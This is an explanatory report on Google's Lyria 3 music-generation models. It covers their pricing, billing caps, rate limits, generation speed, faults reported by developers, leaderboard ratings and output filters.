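| Lyria 3 Clip | $0.04 | $0.036 | $0.032 |
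| Lyria 3 Pro | $0.08 | $0.072 | $0.064 |
| Lyria 2 | $0.06 | $0.054 | $0.048 |

Customers get these discounts of 10% and 20% by committing to spend a certain amount. A three-year commitment just for a preview model would be risky, since Google can shut the model down quickly. However, the plans cover a range of Google Cloud products, so they may suit a company that already spends steadily on the platform.

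### Cost per minute of music

Lyria 3 Pro costs $0.08 per song, whether the song lasts one minute or three. That works out to $0.08 per minute for a one-minute song, $0.04 for a two-minute song and about $0.027 for a three-minute song. Lyria 3 Clip costs $0.04 per clip, and every clip lasts 30 seconds, so it always costs $0.08 per minute.

Lyria 2 is the most expensive of the three for anything longer than 30 seconds. Google Cloud gives its maximum clip length as 32.8 seconds, which comes to about $0.11 per minute. This table shows the cost of generating enough audio for three common lengths:

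| Music needed | Lyria 3 Clip | Lyria 3 Pro | Lyria 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | $0.04 | $0.08 | $0.06 |
| 1 minute | $0.08 (two clips) | $0.08 | $0.12 (two clips) |
| 3 minutes | $0.24 (six clips) | $0.08 | $0.36 (six clips) |

The comparison overstates the value of the two clip models, because six separately composed clips don't make a song. Lyria 3 Pro is usually the better choice for anything longer than 30 seconds, even at the same price.

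Flat pricing can also make short pieces cheaper with Lyria 3 Pro. A developer could generate a three-minute instrumental and cut it into six 30-second pieces for just over $0.013 each, a third of the price of a clip. The pieces would probably sound alike, which might suit different levels of the same game but not a library of varied music.

A three-minute song costs slightly less than three minutes of speech from Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, Google's model for reading text aloud. Speech costs $20 per million audio tokens and uses 25 tokens per second, so three minutes cost $0.09. Video costs far more. Thirty seconds from Veo 3.1, Google's video model, cost $12 at the standard rate for high-definition video and $1.50 at the cheapest rate. Adding a $0.04 Lyria soundtrack would raise even the lower price by less than 3%.

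### Drafts and rejected songs

An app that generates 10,000 clips pays $400. The budget is harder to predict if people choose which songs to keep, because Google charges for every song it delivers, good or bad. The expected cost of a usable song is:

price per song ÷ share of songs that are usable

If one in four Lyria 3 Pro songs is usable, each usable song costs $0.32 ($0.08 ÷ 0.25). The actual share will depend on the prompt and the developer's standards.

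One developer on Google's forum planned to generate a few hundred instrumental tracks, keep the best and combine them into YouTube videos lasting two to three hours (*Requesting allowlist access for lyria-3-pro-preview and lyria-3-clip-preview*). A three-hour video needs 60 three-minute songs. If one song in four were usable, the developer would have to generate 240 and pay $19.20.

Google's advice to try prompts on Lyria 3 Clip first doesn't necessarily save money. Eight drafts and one Lyria 3 Pro song cost $0.40, the same as five Lyria 3 Pro songs. If each of those five songs has a one-in-four chance of being usable, the chance of getting at least one good song is:

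1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%

The eight drafts would therefore have to improve the prompt so much that a single Lyria 3 Pro song had a 76% chance of success. This seems unlikely, since the drafts test only the wording.

Two drafts are easier to justify. Together they cost $0.08, so they save money if they raise the success rate from one in four to more than one in three. Drafts make the most sense for a template that an app will use thousands of times, because the developer pays for them once and every later song benefits.

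### Why AI Studio isn't free for Lyria

Google notes on its price page that AI Studio is free to use in all available regions. This seems to contradict the launch announcement, where Google said developers needed a paid API key to use Lyria 3 in AI Studio.

Google's *Billing* resolves the conflict by explaining that AI Studio is free until a user links a paid key to access paid features. After that, Google charges for all use of that key. Since Lyria 3 has no free tier, a song costs the same in AI Studio as through the API. Developers can switch back to a free project's key when they use AI Studio for models that have a free tier.

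### Failed and blocked requests

Google doesn't charge for requests that fail with an error. On Vertex AI, Google Cloud charges only for requests that return a 200 status code, which means success. The Gemini API exempts developers from paying for "the tokens used" when a request fails with a 400 or 500 error. That rule is worded for models billed by the token, but it presumably covers songs too.

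Failed requests count towards the developer's quota on the Gemini API. In *Since two days Lyria returns 500 INTERNAL*, a developer reported that all 19 test requests to the two Lyria 3 models had failed with a 500 error during a fault that began in late May 2026. Under Google's rules, those requests would have cost nothing but used up part of the quota.

Google warns that its safety filters block some Lyria prompts but doesn't say whether it charges for blocked requests. The status code may not show whether Google charged for a request either, because a server can return 200 for a request it handled without producing any music.

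Developers have had the same problem with Veo. The forum post *Veo 3.1 Fast* asks whether Google bills for blocked videos and notes that the documentation doesn't explain this. Another post, *Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives are burning a huge share*, quotes a message that Veo returned when a request finished without an error but produced no video: "You have not been charged for this attempt." Google can evidently waive the charge in such cases. It probably treats Lyria the same way, but a developer who expects many blocked prompts can check by sending a few and looking at the bill.

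### Spending caps and prepaid credit

In the two weeks before the Lyria 3 launch, Google introduced spending caps for individual projects on 12 March 2026, caps for whole billing accounts on 16 March and prepaid plans on 23 March, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Changelog*, a copy of Google's release notes.

Developers had long wanted such limits. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* describes an August 2025 error that made Google charge Gemini 2.5 Flash users for images they had never generated. Those users had no hard spending limit to contain the charges.

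The account caps depend on how much a customer has already paid:

| Tier | Requirement | Monthly cap | Clips within the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An active billing account | $250 | 6,250 |
| 2 | $100 paid, and three days since the first payment | $2,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since the first payment | $20,000 or more | 500,000 or more |

A new customer who tried to generate 10,000 clips in the first three days would hit the $250 cap. After those three days, Google automatically moves the account to Tier 2 once the customer has paid $100. Customers can also ask for a higher cap. When an account reaches its cap, Google pauses the Gemini API for all of that account's projects until the first day of the next month.

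Developers set the project caps themselves. A cap of $40 a month, for example, limits an app to about 1,000 clips. Spending can exceed the cap because Google's billing data can lag by around ten minutes. An app that generates ten clips a minute could overshoot by 100 clips, or $4.

With a prepaid plan, developers buy credit and Google deducts the cost of each song from it. In *Prepay for the Gemini API to get more control over your spend*, Google presented this as a way to avoid surprise charges at the end of the month. The minimum purchase is $5, down from $10, and buys 125 clips or 62 full songs. New users get this plan by default. Those who qualify can pay afterwards instead, although Google is now moving existing accounts from that plan to prepayment.

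Prepaid credit has some drawbacks:

- **It is shared.** When the balance reaches zero, every API key on the billing account stops working. A company's chatbot could use up the credit and take its music app offline.
- **It expires.** Unused credit disappears after 12 months, and Google refunds it only if the customer switches to paying afterwards.
- **It has to be real money.** New Google Cloud customers get $300 of free credit, but since March 2026 they can't spend it on the Gemini API.

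Automatic reloading prevents the first problem by buying more credit when the balance runs low. Developers can set a monthly limit on these purchases in case a fault in their program keeps triggering them.

### OpenRouter, LiteLLM, WaveSpeedAI and Pika

Developers can also access Lyria through other companies, which is convenient if they use models from several suppliers. These services differ in price and in how well they handle music.

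OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through one API. Its page *Google: Lyria 3 Clip Preview* lists the clip model at $0.04 per song, the same as Google's price, and names Google AI Studio as the only supplier. OpenRouter added the model on 30 March 2026, five days after the launch. The page gives the model's speed as seven tokens per second, a measure typically used for text models.

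LiteLLM is software that lets a company send requests to different suppliers and track its spending in one place. It had no field for the price of a song, so it stores the price in a field meant for images, according to LiteLLM's *Gemini — Lyria (music generation)*, which also warns that the software's token-based cost calculation may not reflect what Google charges for music. Companies that budget with LiteLLM should compare its figures with Google's bill.

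WaveSpeedAI sells access to Lyria 3 Pro through its own API. A program sends a request, receives an ID and checks back until the song is ready. WaveSpeedAI's *Google Lyria 3 Pro Music* lists fields for a seed and a negative prompt, though Pika says the model has neither. WaveSpeedAI could add the negative prompt to the main prompt as text, but that wouldn't work for a seed. Developers who need repeatable results should test the seed field before relying on it.

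Pika undercuts Google's standard prices by 20%. It charges $0.064 for a Lyria 3 Pro song and $0.032 for a clip, so 10,000 clips cost $320 instead of $400. Google Cloud offers the same prices on its three-year plan. Pika may be passing on such a discount, but it doesn't explain how it sets its prices. It says it charges only for successful runs, which is clearer than Google's policy on blocked requests.

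### Why some price trackers show Lyria as free

Several websites that track AI model prices list Lyria 3 Pro as free because they record prices per million tokens, and Lyria has no such price. Its actual price is listed elsewhere.

One tracker's page, *Lyria 3 Pro Preview*, lists $0.00 per million tokens for both input and output, citing OpenRouter, although the description above gives the correct price of $0.08 per song. TopAIHubs' *Google: Lyria 3 Pro Preview* labels the model "Free" just above a description that also gives the correct price.

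The mistake matters more in a cost calculator. Future AGI's *Lyria 3 Pro preview* estimates a monthly bill from the user's expected workload, but it uses a price of zero per token, so the estimate for the model itself would be zero however many songs the user planned to generate. The page lists its prices as verified on 22 October 2026, nearly seven months after the launch.

LLMBase's *Lyria 3 Pro Preview* page mistakenly gives prices of $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, which are Google's basic prices for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a text model. The page also lists a score of 94.1% for Lyria on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. LLMBase has probably confused the two models because their names are similar.

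## Limits on length, editing, repeatability and volume

A clip costs $0.04, so an app may run into other limits before it runs out of budget. Some come from the models, such as the maximum length of a song, and others from the developer's account with Google.

### Length

Lyria 3 Clip always returns 30 seconds of music, even if the prompt asks for a different length. A developer who needs a ten-second jingle has to trim the clip.

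Lyria 3 Pro is more flexible about length. Google promises songs of "a couple of minutes" in its developer guide. The launch entry in Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* (2026) gives a maximum of 184 seconds, the same figure that resellers such as Pika quote. The "duration controls" that Gupta and Miyara advertised are only phrases and timestamps in the prompt.

At 120 BPM, 184 seconds hold exactly 92 bars in 4/4 time. Planning for a few bars fewer would give the last chord time to fade. For a video of a fixed length, a developer can ask for a slightly longer song and fade it out when the video ends.

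Neither model can continue an existing song, because both accept only text and images as input. Ten minutes of background music therefore takes at least four Lyria 3 Pro songs joined with crossfades, in which each song fades out as the next fades in. The joins will be less noticeable if the songs are instrumental and the prompts specify the same tempo and instruments.

### Editing a finished song

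Music generation is single-turn, meaning each request produces a finished song that a later request can't change. If the singer mispronounces a name in a birthday song, the app can't correct just that line. It has to send a new prompt, which produces a new song, probably with a different melody. Google kept this limit in Lyria 3.5.

Google's video model Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash can edit or extend a video it made earlier if the program sends the ID of the original job, according to OpenRouter's description of the model. Lyria 3 has no equivalent feature.

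The cheapest way to work within this limit is to finish the lyrics before generating any music. A text model can draft them, and the user can correct them as often as they like before the app sends them to Lyria. Spelling an unusual name the way it sounds may also help.

Developers can trim a finished song, change its volume or fade it out with ordinary audio software. They can also remove the singing with HTDemucs, the separation software that Adorni and colleagues used in their benchmark. Replacing a weak chorus with one from another song is much harder, because the melody, voice and key probably won't match.

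### Repeating a result

Google warns that results may vary between calls, even with the same prompt. Lyria 2 has a seed setting that reduces this variation, but Google doesn't mention one in its Lyria 3 guide.

PromptLayer, which sells tools for managing prompts, and WaveSpeedAI both list a seed setting, but Pika says Google's model has none. PromptLayer's list, on its page *Lyria 3 Pro Preview*, may be generic, because it also includes temperature and a maximum number of tokens, which are common settings for text models.

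Without a seed, an app can't recreate a song a user has lost, so it should save every song as soon as it arrives, along with the prompt and the model ID.

Making matching versions of a song is also difficult. If an advertiser wants a full song, a 30-second cut and an instrumental version with the same tune, three separate prompts would produce three different tunes. The advertiser should instead generate the full song once, cut the short version from it and remove the vocals for the instrumental. A French version of an English song is harder still, because neither model can replace the singing while keeping the melody.

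Because the output varies, a software test can't expect a new song to match a saved file, but it can check that the response contains audio, that the file is about the right length and that an instrumental contains no singing. To test the rest of the app, such as the player or the download button, developers can use a saved song instead of calling Lyria.

One good song also reveals little about how reliable a prompt is. If a prompt produces unwanted vocals one time in ten, the chance of hearing no vocals in ten songs is:

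0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

A developer would need to generate 29 songs for a 95% chance of catching the problem at least once. With Lyria 3 Pro, that costs $2.32. The developer would have to repeat the test after each significant change to the prompt.

### Request limits on the Gemini API

Google usually limits requests per minute, input tokens per minute and requests per day. Exceeding any one of these limits causes an error. The limits apply to a whole project, so creating more API keys doesn't raise them. The daily count resets at midnight Pacific time.

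Google sets tighter limits for preview models. The limits depend on the model, the account's usage tier and other factors, and developers can see the current figures for their own project in AI Studio. Google says actual capacity may vary, so these figures aren't guaranteed.

Google also limits how much some accounts can spend in any ten-minute period. Whether this applies depends on the account's billing history and standing. At Google's standard prices, the spending limits work out as follows:

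| Tier | Spending limit per 10 minutes | Lyria 3 Clip | Lyria 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | 250 clips | 125 songs |
| 2 and 3 | $200 | 5,000 clips | 2,500 songs |

The project's request limits may stop an app well before it reaches these numbers. A Tier 1 customer who generated 250 clips every ten minutes would reach the $250 monthly cap in just over four hours.

An app that exceeds the spending limit receives a 429 error. Google suggests waiting before trying again, or using shorter prompts and outputs. Shortening them won't help with Lyria because its prices don't depend on length. To spend less, the app has to send fewer requests or use Lyria 3 Clip instead of Lyria 3 Pro. Customers who keep reaching a limit can ask Google to raise it, but Google doesn't promise to agree.

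### Generation time

Adorni and colleagues provide the best measurement of Lyria's speed. They sent ten prompts to each commercial system and measured the time from sending the request to decoding the audio, including any wait in a queue. They reached both Lyria models through fal.ai, a company that resells access to AI models, so a direct request to Google might be faster.

| System | Average time for 30 seconds of music |
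|---|---|
| Stable Audio 2.5 | 5.6 seconds |
| Stable Audio 3 | 9.8 seconds |
| Lyria 3 | 11.6 seconds |
| Lyria 2 | 36.4 seconds |

The $0.04 price listed for Lyria 3 suggests that the test used Lyria 3 Clip. It was about three times as fast as Lyria 2, and its times varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.8 seconds against 11.9. Stable Audio 2.5 took half as long as Lyria 3. ACE-Step, an open model that developers can run themselves, took 2.3 seconds on a powerful graphics processor.

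There is less evidence for Lyria 3 Pro. Eachlabs, another reseller, gives an average generation time of about one minute on its page *Lyria 3 Pro Preview* but doesn't explain how it measured this. The figure is plausible, since generating a three-minute song in one minute would be only slightly faster, per second of music, than Lyria 3 Clip was in the benchmark.

OpenRouter reports much shorter times, 2.69 seconds for Lyria 3 Clip and 6.97 seconds for Lyria 3 Pro. It defines latency as the total time for a request, but these figures are so far below the others that they may include requests that failed quickly. They are a poor basis for setting a timeout. A 30-second timeout should be enough for most clips, but it would cut off an average Lyria 3 Pro song if Eachlabs is right.

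A wait of 12 seconds is acceptable in a greeting-card app that shows a progress bar. A game that needs music to change as soon as a monster appears would have to generate the tracks in advance or use Lyria RealTime.

### Large jobs without batch processing

At launch, Google described Lyria 3 Clip as "optimized for speed and high-volume requests." The benchmark supports the claim about speed, at least compared with Lyria 2, but the claim about high-volume requests is more doubtful.

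If each clip takes 11.6 seconds, a program that requests one at a time would need about 32 hours to generate 10,000 clips. Running five requests at once would cut this to about six and a half hours, but would produce about 26 clips a minute, slightly more than the Tier 1 spending limit allows. Tier 2 has a much higher spending limit, so the limits on requests per minute and per day will probably determine how long the job takes. These request limits had already kept Lyria out of the large study by Keating and colleagues.

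Lyria 3 Clip doesn't support the Batch API, Google's usual tool for large jobs. The API lets developers submit many requests together and collect the results later, under separate rate limits. Its absence is surprising for a model meant for high volumes.

Developers therefore have to build their own queue. The program keeps a list of songs to make and sends a few requests at a time. When it receives a 429 error, it waits before trying again, and waits longer after each failure. It also marks each song as finished once it has saved the file, so that developers don't pay for the same songs twice after a crash.

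A music library can run such a queue overnight. Apps that generate a song for each user are less flexible, because demand may peak at one time of day. An alarm clock app could spread the work by making each user's song an hour or two early, although the weather report in the lyrics would be slightly out of date.

### Quotas and regions on Vertex AI

Vertex AI has its own quotas, which may differ from the Gemini API's limits. Google Cloud limits Lyria 2 to ten requests per minute in each region. Each request can return up to four clips, for a maximum of 40 clips per minute. In Google's examples for Lyria 3, each request returns one song, so the same quota would allow only ten songs per minute.

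The region a customer chooses also controls where Google stores the data, according to Google Cloud's Lyria overview. The choice of region may explain some failed requests. In *I need assistance with getting allowlist access for the Lyria 3 preview*, hz_fuhrer reported a 404 error for Lyria 3 Clip in the `us-central1` region, although the account could already use Gemini and Veo on the platform. Another developer successfully used Lyria 3 Pro through the `global` location.

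Requests to `global` can also return a 404 error. Sudeep_Bansal reported one in *Requesting allowlist access for lyria-3-pro-preview on Vertex AI*, but had sent the request to `predict`, the method for Lyria 2. The successful request used the Interactions format. Both developers thought Google had to approve their projects, though one reply to Sudeep_Bansal said missing permissions might also be the cause. Before asking for approval, it is worth trying the `global` location with the Interactions format and checking the service account's permissions.

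Companies that must keep data in one country should confirm the supported regions with Google Cloud before they build anything, because `global` doesn't specify a country. OpenRouter doesn't meet this requirement for European companies, since its option to keep requests within the EU doesn't cover either Lyria 3 model.

### Other unsupported features

Google's input limit of 131,072 tokens is unlikely to constrain anyone writing a song. OpenRouter lists 1,048,576 tokens for both models, but Google's figure is the safer one to use.

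Google also lists several features of its text models that Lyria 3 Clip doesn't support:

- **Function calling.** The model can't ask the developer's program for information, such as the user's next appointment. The program has to fetch it first and put it in the prompt.
- **Search and web links.** The model can't look up last night's football score or read a page from its address. The same applies to Google Maps and to searches of the developer's own files.
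- **Caching.** Google can't store a long prompt template for reuse, so the program has to send the whole template each time. This doesn't raise the cost.
- **Live API.** The model can't take part in a live audio conversation.

A text model can make up for most of these gaps. For example, it can search the web for the football score and write a prompt with the correct result. Each song then costs slightly more and takes a few seconds longer to make.

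### Faults reported by developers

Developers have reported several faults on Google's forum. These are individual reports, so they can't show how common each problem is.

The most detailed reports, in the thread *Since two days Lyria returns 500 INTERNAL*, describe the 500 errors of late May 2026. One developer had been having trouble since 16 May, and only five of 18 requests had succeeded. After 22:52 UTC on 27 May, every request failed, including an exact copy of one that had just worked. A Gemini text model still worked with the same key, so the key and the billing account were probably not the cause. The failed Lyria 3 Pro requests took 26 to 41 seconds, so the fault probably occurred while the model was generating the song.

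A Google employee replied that the company couldn't reproduce the error. Another developer in the thread got Lyria working again by moving to Vertex AI. That makes Vertex AI a useful backup for an app that must stay available, but developers have to set it up beforehand because it requires a different login method and request format. The first developer also noted that Google's status page didn't appear to cover the Lyria previews, so apps should record their own error rates.

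In *Paid Tier 2 project gets Lyria 3 Pro HTTP 403 across multiple API keys*, M_U reported getting a 403 access error with each of three keys from a paid project in Japan, despite being well below the rate limits. M_U suspected that a security check was wrongly blocking the account. A Google employee continued the conversation in private messages, so the cause remains unclear.

A 429 error on every request may mean that the project is using free trial credit, which Google no longer accepts for the Gemini API. In *Requesting allowlist access for lyria-3-pro-preview and lyria-3-clip-preview*, the developer who planned long YouTube videos was using this credit but took the error to mean that the models required special approval. Adding a paid plan would probably have solved the problem.

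OpenRouter's figures suggest that reliability was still a problem in late November 2026. Its page *Lyria 3 Pro Preview* gave an uptime of 33.87%, compared with 95.55% on its page for Lyria 3 Clip. OpenRouter doesn't explain the difference, which could come from a fault at Google or a limit on OpenRouter's own account. Direct requests to Google may therefore have failed less often. The low uptime still matters to OpenRouter's customers, because OpenRouter has no second supplier to send their requests to.

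## How listeners and researchers rate the music

In blind listening tests, people rank Lyria 3 Pro above most competing music models but below the best ones from Suno and Mureka. Lyria 3 Clip has been tested much less, with one automated benchmark and no large listening test.

### How the listening test works

Most of the evidence comes from the Music Arena, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Under the company's *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, two models receive the same prompt. An evaluator listens to at least ten seconds of each track and picks a favourite without knowing which models made them.

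Artificial Analysis removes some differences that could sway the vote. It sets the tracks to about the same loudness, converts them all to MP3 and deletes any information that identifies the maker. Each model gets one attempt per prompt, so nobody can submit only the best of several songs. The target length is about three minutes, or the closest length the model supports.

Artificial Analysis used to count votes from the public but now counts only those from private evaluators it has approved. It doesn't say how many evaluators there are or whether they have musical training. *Music Arena*, a 2025 paper about a separate academic platform, argues for public voting because people who come to generate music for themselves use the models more realistically. Using a private panel loses some of that realism but allows more control over who votes.

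The test differs from what many developers will do with Lyria. In the test, the model writes its own lyrics, so the votes don't measure how well it sings lyrics supplied by a user. Some prompts come from users and are limited to 200 characters, much shorter than a timed plan with full lyrics. An evaluator can also vote on a three-minute song before hearing the first chorus.

### How votes become ratings

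Artificial Analysis calculates the ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each music model a strength based on all the votes at once. If A is three times as strong as B, listeners should prefer A in three out of four comparisons. Artificial Analysis then converts the strengths to a scale like Elo, the rating system used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that a listener prefers A to B is:

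1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

| A's lead over B | Chance that a listener prefers A |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 50 points | 57% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

The last row matches *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report on an unrelated AI model, which states that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Artificial Analysis describes its scale only as "Elo-like", so the percentages in this section assume the standard Elo formula.

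The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave them unchanged. Artificial Analysis therefore fixes one model, the anchor, at 1000 and rates the others relative to it.

### Lyria 3 Pro's ratings

On the newer vocal leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, Lyria 3 Pro has a rating of 1048 and ranks sixth of 13 models, based on 3,158 samples. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1030 to 1066. This table compares it with some of the others:

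| Model | Vocal rating | Chance that a listener prefers it to Lyria 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Suno v6 | 1144 | 63% |
| Suno v6-mini | 1132 | 62% |
| Mureka V9.5 | 1102 | 58% |
| Mureka V9 | 1063 | 52% |
| Lyria 3.5 | 1051 | 50% |
| Lyria 3 Pro | 1048 | – |
| Eleven Music v2.5 | 1016 | 45% |
| MiniMax Music 3.0 (anchor) | 1000 | 43% |
| Melodia v3 | 964 | 38% |

Lyria 3 Pro should win more than one in three comparisons even against the leader. Artificial Analysis gives it a range from fourth to sixth place because Mureka V9 and Lyria 3.5 are so close to it.

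Some of its competitors are also much newer. Suno launched v6 in September 2026, more than five months after Lyria 3 Pro came out, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). But Suno was ahead even before v6. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's AI models, includes an older version of the vocal leaderboard. Suno V5.5 is first at 1170 and Lyria 3 Pro is eighth of 14 at 1082, based on 9,340 samples.

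Lyria 3 Pro ranks sixth of 16 on Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*, in a version from September 2026 or later that still used public votes. Its rating is 1102 ± 13, based on 2,959 samples. Mureka V9 leads with 1177, so listeners can be expected to prefer it to Lyria 3 Pro about 61% of the time.

The instrumental leaderboard is also the best independent evidence that Google's music has improved. Lyria 2's score is fixed at 1000 as the reference point, and based on Lyria 3 Pro's score, listeners would be expected to choose it over Lyria 2 in about 64% of comparisons. Some of that advantage may come from length, since Lyria 2 makes clips of about 30 seconds and Lyria 3 Pro can fill the three minutes that Artificial Analysis asks for.

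Listeners rated Lyria 3.5 only three points above Lyria 3 Pro for vocals, well within the margin of error, and 17 points below it for instrumentals. Google, however, calls Lyria 3.5 "our best-sounding music generation model" in *Create your best tracks yet with Lyria 3.5 in Gemini* (2026).

Lyria 3 Clip isn't on either leaderboard. Its music may resemble Lyria 3 Pro's, but Google hasn't said how closely the two models are related, so the ratings may not apply to both.

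### The 35-point difference between vocals and instrumentals

*Lyria 3 Pro, the Google API music model*, a page on the technology site rgb.ir, reports that the model "stands thirty five points lower on vocals than on instrumental". It concludes that the model's music works better in the background than as the main attraction. The page doesn't give the two ratings, but a companion page, *Best AI for generating music*, names the Artificial Analysis leaderboards as the source. The site consulted Google's documentation on 12 August 2026, so the ratings probably date from around then. Lyria 3 Pro was fifth for instrumentals and eighth for vocals.

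Lyria 3 Pro's vocal and instrumental ratings can't be compared directly because the leaderboards have different anchors. The older vocal leaderboard set FUZZ-1.1 Pro, a model from Producer.ai, at 1000. The instrumental one used Lyria 2, which can't generate vocals. In the versions described above, Lyria 3 Pro's two ratings were 1102 and 1082, which differ by 20 points. The difference would have been six points if both leaderboards had used FUZZ-1.1 Pro as the anchor, and 40 if both had used Eleven Music.

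A model's rating also depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. The *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that adding or removing competitors can change every rating on a similar leaderboard for models that analyse tables. Lyria 3 Pro's instrumental rank fell from fifth to sixth once StepAudio 3 Music was on the leaderboard, but that drop is not evidence of any change in Lyria itself.

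It is more useful to compare Lyria 3 Pro with the same competitors on both leaderboards:

| Competitor | Lyria 3 Pro's instrumental lead | Lyria 3 Pro's vocal lead |
|---|---|---|
| Suno V5.5 | −69 | −88 |
| Suno V5 | −35 | −13 |
| MiniMax Music 2.6 | +39 | −9 |
| FUZZ-1.1 Pro | +88 | +82 |
| Eleven Music | +100 | +60 |

Ten competitors appear on both, and Lyria 3 Pro did better on instrumentals against all of them except Suno V5. This is some evidence that Lyria 3 Pro was more competitive in instrumental music, although several of the differences are small.

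The leaderboard results don't show that Lyria's vocals are worse than its instrumentals, because evaluators never compared a Lyria song with a Lyria instrumental. MiniMax Music 2.6 may do better against Lyria on the vocal leaderboard because its own vocals are unusually good, not because Lyria's are bad.

Even how Lyria ranks against other models for vocals depends on the version of the leaderboard. MiniMax Music 2.6 was nine points ahead of Lyria 3 Pro on the older vocal leaderboard but is 50 points behind on the newer one. The change of evaluators may explain this, but Artificial Analysis also updated its statistical method in October 2026, and the two versions include different models. For the same reasons, the fall in Lyria 3 Pro's vocal rating from 1082 to 1048 doesn't mean that its songs got worse.

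Artificial Analysis publishes separate ratings for genres with enough votes. Developers who need one kind of music can check these, since a model that does well overall may still be a poor choice for a genre such as jazz.

### Automated tests and lyric accuracy

The benchmark by Adorni and colleagues, which probably used Lyria 3 Clip, appears to be the only academic study that has scored Lyria 3's output. Besides the separate scores for tempo, genre and other qualities, it gives each system an overall score for how closely the music matches the intended description:

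| System | Overall match, out of 1 |
|---|---|
| Lyria 3 | 0.634 |
| Stable Audio 2.5 | 0.634 |
| Stable Audio 3 | 0.631 |
| Lyria 2 | 0.585 |
| MusicGen Large, the best open model | 0.541 |

The match between the prompt and the sound makes up 40% of the score, genre 35%, and tempo and timbre the remaining 25%. To test whether the small differences in score were meaningful, Adorni and colleagues recalculated the scores 10,000 times with different random selections from their 100 reference recordings. Neither Stable Audio model scored reliably higher or lower than Lyria 3.

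No people listened to the tracks in this study, and the software had removed any singing. A dull folk tune at the right tempo could score higher than a lovely one at the wrong tempo. The result is good evidence that Lyria 3 follows a general description better than Lyria 2 does, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone would enjoy the music.

Researchers usually test lyric accuracy by transcribing the singing with speech recognition and counting the wrong words. Nobody appears to have done this for Lyria 3. Accuracy matters when a birthday song has to get a name right, but it is a weak guide to what people like. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) tested how well lyric accuracy predicts which of two songs listeners prefer. Choosing the song with fewer errors matched listeners' preference in only 60% of 225 comparisons, while guessing would match about 50%. Listeners also cared about how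 natural the voice sounded and whether the words suited the style.

Other companies' studies don't show how Lyria compares, because they leave it out. In *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared their model with four competitors from Suno, Mureka and MiniMax. They used two automatic rating tools, which gave conflicting results for Mureka V9. One gave it the lowest score of the five models for production quality, and the other gave it the highest for mixing. Developers who want to check Lyria's sound this way should therefore use more than one tool and listen to some tracks themselves.

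A company's own listening tests can also be more favorable than outside ones. The Qwen Team found that professional listeners preferred its model to Mureka V8 58.3% of the time. In the public arena, where the model competed under the name JazzCat, its rating was 21 points below Mureka V8's, which implies a win rate of about 47%. Differences in prompts and listeners may explain the gap, but it is a reason for caution about Google's internal results. The Batch reports that Google found in its evaluations that Lyria 3 had better audio quality than Lyria 2. The arena results support that finding for Lyria 3 Pro's instrumentals, but there is no similar outside check for Lyria 3 Clip.

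### Google's "studio-quality" claim

Google Cloud says developers can use the Lyria 3 models to build "studio-quality audio production" into their apps, but doesn't define the phrase. The models' output format, 44.1 kHz stereo, fits that description because it is the standard for CDs, but a bad recording can have the same format.

Nobody appears to have published a test in which listeners judge whether Lyria's songs sound as good as professional studio recordings. The arena compares AI models only with each other, so a high rank there doesn't show that a model's songs match studio recordings. Adorni and colleagues used commercial recordings, but only to check whether the generated music had similar characteristics.

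Several other parts of the claim are also untested:

- Whether a Lyria 3 Pro song holds together for three minutes, since arena voters can stop listening after ten seconds.
- Whether the singing is equally good in all the languages Google supports. The Qwen Team describes the vocal leaderboard as a ranking of English-language systems.
- Whether WAV files from Lyria 3 Pro are good enough for professional editing. Artificial Analysis converts everything to MP3 before the vote.
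- Whether people find Lyria 3 Clip's music as good as Lyria 3 Pro's.

A developer can run a small blind test for a particular use, such as comparing Lyria's background music with tracks from a stock library. The tracks should be equally loud, and the listeners shouldn't know which are AI-generated. With 100 independent votes, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, which is small enough to detect a favourite that wins 65% of the time but too large to separate two options as close as Lyria 3 Pro and Lyria 3.5.

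## Filters, watermarks and rights in the output

Google checks the prompt for a song, relies on the model's training to limit harmful lyrics, compares the finished music with existing works and adds an inaudible watermark. These steps lower the chance that an app will publish a copy of someone else's song, but they don't resolve a US lawsuit in which a group of musicians disputes Google's right to train Lyria on the music it used.

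### Checks on the prompt and the finished music

Safety filters check every prompt first. Google says they block requests for a specific artist's voice or for copyrighted lyrics.

Google doesn't explain how the filters recognise copyrighted lyrics. They could miss an obscure song. They could also block a songwriter who pastes in their own published lyrics, since the request has no field for proving ownership. An app that accepts lyrics should tell the user when Google has blocked a prompt and let them reword it.

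Google's rules for users also forbid illegal activity, violations of privacy, misleading content, and sexually explicit, violent or hateful material, according to its model card. Google doesn't say how much of this the prompt filters catch. An app for schools should probably add its own check, which is fairly easy because each song comes back with its lyrics, and the app can scan them before it plays the audio.

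Google DeepMind also filters and labels the model's training data to make harmful lyrics less likely. Google had specialist teams from outside the development group try to make the model break the company's safety policies, but it hasn't published how often they succeeded.

After generation, Google uses filters "to check outputs against existing content", as Google put it at launch. It leaves out most of what a developer would want to know:

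- which songs it compares the output with
- whether it looks for similar melodies, lyrics or recordings
- how close a match has to be
- whether the developer gets an error or a different song when there is a match

Google already owns a system for this kind of comparison, YouTube's Content ID, which checks uploaded videos against recordings supplied by rights holders. The musicians suing Google say Content ID's database holds more than 50 million files. Google hasn't said whether Lyria uses it. The system would miss songs that nobody had added, and software that is good at finding copied recordings may be worse at recognizing an old tune in a new arrangement.

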